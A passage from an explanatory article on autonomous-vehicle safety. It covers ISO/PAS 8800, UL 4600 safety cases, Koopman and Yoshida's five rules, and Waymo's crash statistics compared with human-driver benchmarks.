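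Waymo still held to that in August 2026. It once used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turns green, but gradually moved to fewer, larger ones, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In its current compromise, described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers can train the whole chain together, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features, which other software can check while the car drives. Waymo (2026) says a separate safety system monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes.

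Waymo competes with the companies whose method it criticises, so its verdict is not neutral. But its argument is good, because a checker with access to information about objects and roads can apply rules that it could not apply with only a steering command. Waymo describes the checker as "AI-based" too, so the checker needs its own evidence, above all that it does not fail on the same occasions as the software it monitors.

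Engineers also disagree on how to test a complete driving system. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) identify choosing the scenarios and scoring the results as open problems. They tested four end-to-end systems in simulated critical situations where a safe response exists, so any crash counts against the system. Their results differed considerably from the same systems' scores on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark. A developer could therefore make a system look better or worse by choosing a different test.

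### From Annex D to ISO/PAS 8800

ISO began to fill the gap in software development with Annex D of the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. Under its guidance on machine learning, engineers look for sources of functional insufficiencies in the training data and the training process. For example, the data may leave out part of the operational design domain, or the network may learn a coincidental pattern in the images. The annex is informative, so a developer can conform to the standard without following it.

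ISO/PAS 8800 is much broader. It covers faults in the hardware and software that run an AI model, as ISO 26262 does, and inadequate outputs that occur when nothing has failed, as ISO 21448 does. It sets out a separate lifecycle for the AI parts of a car, from safety requirements through design, data and testing to monitoring on the road. The developer then assembles the evidence into an argument that the AI is safe enough for its role. BSI, the British standards body, published a use case in January 2025 that applies this process to a detection function.

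These invented figures for a pedestrian detector illustrate the steps. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, including half a second to react. If a pedestrian comes into view at 35 metres, the detector has 14 metres, or ten frames, to notice them. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one injury in 10 million hours, the car meets a pedestrian in its path once in 100 hours, and half of all complete misses end in injury. The safety requirement is then at most one complete miss in 50,000 encounters. If low sun blinds the detector once in 10,000 encounters, its miss rate is five times the limit.

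Engineers then use the requirement to decide what data to collect. They list what might matter (light, weather, clothing, posture, wheelchairs, people half hidden by parked cars) and collect enough examples of each important combination. They check the labels, because the network learns to ignore people who resemble those the annotators overlooked. If the annotators overlooked the same kind of person in the test data, the test will count the network's mistake as correct. Engineers also put all frames from one drive in either the training data or the test data, because splitting them would mean testing the network on images almost identical to ones it has learned from.

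Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement would take about 150,000 representative encounters without a complete miss. A targeted test needs far fewer. If low sun is the only known cause of blindness, engineers can seek out a few hundred low-sun encounters and measure how often a radar detects the pedestrian when the camera does not. If the radar succeeds nine times in ten, the combined miss rate is one in 100,000, which is within the limit. But this calculation covers only the cause the engineers know about, so they still need broad testing to look for others.

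After release, the developer can record every case in which the radar reported an obstacle and the camera network did not. Some will be false alarms from the radar, but others will involve new triggering conditions or new objects, such as a type of scooter that did not exist when the engineers collected the data. Each correction requires retraining the network, then repeating the old tests along with the new one.

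### The parts that nobody rated

This work does little good if the developer applies it to the wrong components. Safety teams have tended to leave parts rated QM, the lowest rating in ISO 26262, out of further analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that this is a mistake for AI, because a QM-rated perception component can still create the kind of hazards ISO 21448 covers.

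In lane-keeping assistance, for example, a network that finds lane markings might inherit the QM rating given to a gentle drift. Suppose the network mistakes a line of fresh tar for a lane marking every time the car passes a certain repair. No component has malfunctioned, and the drift is as gentle as the analysis assumed, but a driver who has come to trust the system may no longer be watching for it. The QM rating depended on the driver being attentive, so analysts applying ISO 21448 would check whether that assumption still holds.

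A modern car may contain many AI components, and fully analysing each one would be slow and expensive. A quick screening seems a reasonable compromise. Engineers could trace where each network's output goes and analyse in depth only the networks that can influence the car's movement or the driver's attention.

Even a developer who follows all of these documents has to supply most of the numbers in the pedestrian example. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for safety requirements on the detector and for suitable data, but the developer decides how many missed encounters are tolerable, which differences between pedestrians matter, and how many examples of each are enough. The developer also chooses whether to count misses by frame or by encounter, how much weight to give a simulated encounter compared with a real one, and how large a change to the network requires a complete retest. Two competent teams could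 make different choices for the same car and both claim to have followed the guidance.

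## Safety cases, UL 4600 and Yoshida's work with Phil Koopman

Developers who have to choose so many numbers themselves can at least record and defend their choices in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 already requires one, but that safety case covers only functional safety and draws its evidence from development records. On 1 April 2020, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American non-profit standards body, published UL 4600, which extends the safety case to the whole autonomous vehicle.

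A safety case starts from a claim. For the pedestrian detector in the earlier example, the claim might be that it misses a pedestrian for a whole encounter at most once in 50,000 encounters on its approved routes. The argument consists of reasons to believe this: the camera network performs well in ordinary light, the radar compensates for it in low sun, and the test encounters resemble those the car will meet in service. Each reason needs evidence, such as 150,000 recorded encounters without a complete miss, the results of the low-sun trial, and a record of how the team chose its test streets.

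Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim could be false even though all the evidence is accurate. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, give an example in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A network trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Suppose the test streets had no roadworks, but workers in yellow account for one encounter in 1,000 on the approved routes. If the detector misses one in ten of them, it fails once in 10,000 encounters from this cause alone, which is five times the limit.

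The team could answer this defeater with more training data and a new test. It could also narrow the claim to routes without roadworks, but then it would need evidence for another claim, that the car recognises and avoids roadworks.

### What UL 4600 adds and leaves out

Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over other standards. A team can do its hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and its search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 (SOTIF), then use the results as evidence in the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't require either standard, but it requires the team to cover whatever the safety of the whole system depends on. It includes long lists of prompts to remind the team what to consider.

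UL 4600 also covers the total risk of the whole item and strongly recommends adding up the individual risks. Koopman and Widen point out that carmakers tend to assess hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to work out the net risk of the whole system. Risks that each look acceptable alone can add up, as the 1,000 rare hazard types did in the earlier example. UL 4600 also includes damage to property and the environment as losses, whereas ISO 26262 includes only harm to people.

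UL 4600 also makes more allowance for what developers don't know at launch. It requires them to track safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal a false assumption in the safety case. One could be how often the radar catches an object that the detector missed. If that rises from one encounter in 10,000 to one in 2,000, the team knows that part of its argument is failing, perhaps before anyone is hurt.

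UL 4600 does not set a pass/fail performance level or an acceptable level of risk. Underwriters Laboratories says the standard also does not cover road testing or the ethics of releasing a product. The standard requires an independent assessor, who can work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Koopman and Widen note that the people who write the safety case also define what "safe" means in it. A developer could therefore pick a lenient target, argue carefully that the car meets it, and reasonably claim to conform. Koopman has since written in his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, about how to make UL 4600 objective and repeatable enough for regulators.

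Robotaxi companies use safety cases. Waymo uses one to decide whether a software release is ready. Amazon's Zoox sets a target for the estimated risk of its whole system, but according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), it does not regard such a number as a replacement for ISO 26262. Zoox also considers the number inadequate for rare emergencies, so it tests the robotaxi in a separate set of simulated emergencies, where it must do at least as well as a nominal human driver.

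### Yoshida's coverage in 2020

Yoshida (2020) covered the new standard for EE Times in the month it appeared, describing it as one of nearly ten industry efforts on self-driving safety. Yoshida wrote that the industry was "perhaps" finally coming together. Companies that had each hoped to dominate the market were forming coalitions, Yoshida reported, because the step from Level 2 to Level 3 had proved much harder than they expected.

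| Effort | Who led it | What it was meant to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety First for Automated Driving, on its way to becoming ISO 4804 | Eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu | A general method for designing and testing an automated driving system |
| The Autonomous | TTTech Auto, a supplier of safety software and hardware | A reference design with common interfaces |
| IEEE P2846, later IEEE 2846 | A group chaired by Jack Weast of Intel | Assumptions about other road users |
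| UL 4600 | Underwriters Laboratories, with Koopman | What a safety case must address |

The disagreement was mostly about the level of detail. Several industry sources told Yoshida that the planned ISO document was too generic to help carmakers soon. Stefan Poledna, TTTech Auto's chief technology officer, wanted something more concrete. He said that even agreeing on a "doer-and-checker" design, in which one part of the system drives and another checks it, would be a huge achievement for the industry. Weast defended the ISO document as "a big umbrella" but was working on a much narrower problem. He guessed that the industry would need close to a dozen technical blocks and that ISO 26262 and SOTIF covered only one of them, safe operation.

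Poledna and Weast each recommended the kind of work their own company was leading, so neither was neutral. But these efforts competed only partly. Intel took part in the ISO project, the IEEE group and the UL 4600 panel. Waymo, which had previously worked separately, supplied the IEEE group's vice chair. Weast favored cooperation because, in his view, companies that can't agree on what safety means, even on a safe distance between cars, will struggle to convince a regulator.

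### Five rules and the standards

Koopman was one of Yoshida's sources for that article and is now Yoshida's co-author. He is also the "primary author" of UL 4600, as he told Congress in testimony (Koopman, 2023), so when the two call for conformance to industry standards, he is partly recommending his own work. He states in his FAQ that he has no formal tie to Underwriters Laboratories beyond his vote on the panel, and that the organisation does not sell assessments. Still, their joint articles are advocacy by a journalist and an expert with a stake in the outcome, so they are a different kind of evidence from Yoshida's earlier reporting.

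In 2026, Yoshida and Koopman summed up their first season in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*. They name no particular standard, but each rule has consequences for the standards.

Rule One is to define "safe enough" broadly. In their podcast on the subject, Koopman and Yoshida list what that requires:

- net crash statistics at least as good as a human driver's, for a comparable car and road
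- no reckless driving
- no shifting of risk onto vulnerable people
- absence of unreasonable risk, which is how ISO 26262 defines safety
- conformance to standards
- no harmful side effects, such as blocking fire trucks
- accountability for breaking road rules
- meeting the safety requirements of everyone else with a stake

These are thresholds, so a very good result on one cannot make up for failing another. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman defends the approach with a thought experiment in which self-driving cars cut annual American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He doubts that the public would accept this. He also finds absence of unreasonable risk too weak a standard on its own, because in practice regulators order a recall only when they can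 identify a specific defect. A fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no such defect and still make the roads more dangerous.

Koopman and Widen propose writing the thresholds into the definitions. A system would be acceptably safe if its safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint, including limits on both total harm and patterns of harm. They also drop the words "in a given environment" from UL 4600's definition of a safety case, because a driverless car must respond acceptably when a sudden storm takes it outside its operational design domain. The proposal makes it harder to exclude a problem by definition, but someone still has to decide who has a stake and where each threshold lies, and UL 4600 leaves much the same decisions to the developer.

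Rule Two is to earn trust through transparent actions. In *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, Yoshida complains that companies answer almost every question about a mishap by saying safety is their top priority, and say little about the cause or the remedy. The historian Peter Norton told Yoshida and Koopman that an American railway coined "Safety First" in 1910, when railways were under pressure over deaths and injuries. Yoshida and Koopman want companies to explain each incident and publish a dashboard that tracks their fixes. UL 4600 requires neither and lets a developer keep the whole safety case private, so Koopman is asking for more than his own standard requires.

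Rule Three is to divide the work clearly between the computer and people. Yoshida argues for this at length in the article on remote operators, the staff who advise a robotaxi when it gets stuck. She argues that if an operator's advice changes where the car goes, a mistake can hurt someone. Companies tend to say that these people do not drive and so have no safety role, which Koopman calls "a false dichotomy". He sorts the human work into six roles (operation, supervision, decision, response, standby and maintenance), each of which can be done on site or remotely. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman cites a preliminary NTSB report in which a remote operator's mistake contributed to a robotaxi passing a school bus when it should have stopped.

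Suppose a car stops behind a school bus, cannot detect whether the bus's lights are flashing, and requests help. An operator with a poor video image tells it to go. The car had no fault, and its request was appropriate. Whether engineers would find this hazard in advance depends on where they draw the boundary of the item. If the boundary includes only the car, they don't have to analyse a late or mistaken answer from the operator. Koopman and Widen include the supporting infrastructure, but acknowledge that ISO 26262 also allows other readings.

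The boundary also matters after a crash. Koopman told Yoshida that if the company insists the operator had no safety role, victims may have to prove a defect in the computer driver, and such a case is more expensive and harder to win than an ordinary negligence claim.

Rule Four requires a company to have a realistic plan for edge cases. Yoshida and Koopman say that nobody will ever find them all, so the car must detect when it is in a situation it was not trained for, make itself temporarily safe and call for help. ISO 21448 relies more on finding enough hazardous scenarios before release, which works badly if there are very many rare types, as in the earlier example with 100,000. But detecting unfamiliar situations is also hard, because a network that was not trained on yellow jackets may report an empty road with full confidence, and the car would then not call for help. A safety case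 that relies on Rule Four therefore needs evidence of how often the car detects situations it was not trained for.

Rule Five, to respect the limits of people and machines, is mostly about advanced Level 2 cars, which may complete a whole trip without help but still need a driver ready to intervene. UL 4600 was not written for cars that a human supervises, so the safety argument for them has to rely on ISO 21448's treatment of foreseeable misuse and the controllability ratings in ISO 26262. Those ratings become less plausible as the system improves and the driver has less to do.

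### The case for counting crashes

The opposing view is that results matter more than conformance to a process standard, which is a means of preventing crashes. If a fleet has driven far enough, anyone can count its crashes instead. *Five Rules* offers no data showing that cars built to the standards crash less. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video".

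The largest such dataset comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
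|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about three quarters.

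Average human drivers include drunk ones and people in old cars, so they are a fairly low standard. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, that used a higher standard. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. The low pedestrian and cyclist figures are also evidence against the fear that robotaxis protect their passengers at the expense of people outside.

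An outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, supports this. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the narratives of crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. With only 64 crashes, the reduction could be off by about eight percentage points either way through chance.

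The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Austin had 4% more, but the sample was small. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Waymo because it counts all the Waymo crashes that a human driver should report, but only the human crashes that were reported, and about half of all crashes go unreported. But Electrek notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human ones, so easier roads may explain part of the gap. The study could assess only Waymo, since no other company publishes its driverless mileage, and its conclusions are limited to the vehicles studied.

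The title claim of journalist David Zipper's January 2026 article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is now hard to defend for injury crashes on city streets, though only in Waymo's case.

### What the crash rates miss

Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, replies that a better crash rate is "table stakes, not a victory criterion". One of his reasons is that past miles may not predict how the next software release will drive. Waymo pools data across releases to get a large enough sample. If its fleet drove three million miles a week and an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about 16 after four weeks instead of 8, but the pooled reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo has to judge the update before releasing it, and does so through its safety case rather than these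 statistics. Still, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes up to 2024, and Waymo's figure to mid-2026 is 82%. The methods differ and the periods overlap, but the similarity suggests that Waymo has released many updates without a large decline in safety.

Deaths are harder to assess. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few for a firm comparison. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to make one, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. But its count of serious-injury crashes includes fatal ones, and even if chance had produced eight such crashes instead of three, the count would still be 86% below the benchmark. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo leaves out a crash when it cannot obtain the police report in time. Koopman's objection therefore holds for deaths but is much weaker for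 severe crashes in general.

His strongest point concerns dangerous driving that causes no crash. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, or delays a fire engine, adds nothing to the injury count. By 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxi interference. *Safety metrics and autonomous vehicle deployment* (Goswami, 2026) quotes Yoshida's remark that safety may "no longer be about car crashes" and cites a database kept by the city of Austin. In a quarter of the incidents reported there between July 2023 and June 2026, robotaxis had blocked traffic or ignored directions from the police. This is a share of reported incidents, without mileage or a human baseline, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

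In *Quick Fixes Aren't Working for AVs*, Koopman and Yoshida count three Waymo recalls that each followed a failed quick fix, for problems with flooded roads, stopped school buses and freeway construction zones. A safety case should help, since each repeat incident is a defeater for the claim that the fix worked. But Waymo already had a safety case when its fixes failed, so having one does not guarantee that fixes will work. An outsider can't tell whether the argument was weak or Waymo did not act on it, because the company has not had to publish the details.

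The two sides differ most over a fleet that crashes much less than human drivers but has not shown conformance. Read strictly, Koopman's thresholds make such a fleet unacceptable, even though removing it would send its passengers back to drivers who crash more. He appears to allow that the size of the safety advantage matters. In the podcast, he and Yoshida consider a car 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and say that below 100 times "you have to ask more questions". Waymo's injury-crash rate is between five and six times better than that of human drivers. Koopman admits that expecting conformance is controversial and thinks conformance will come over time. Regulators could accommodate both positions by letting an existing fleet with a good record continue, but requiring an independently assessed safety case before it adds freeways, a new city or a major software release. Past crash rates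 are least informative about those changes.
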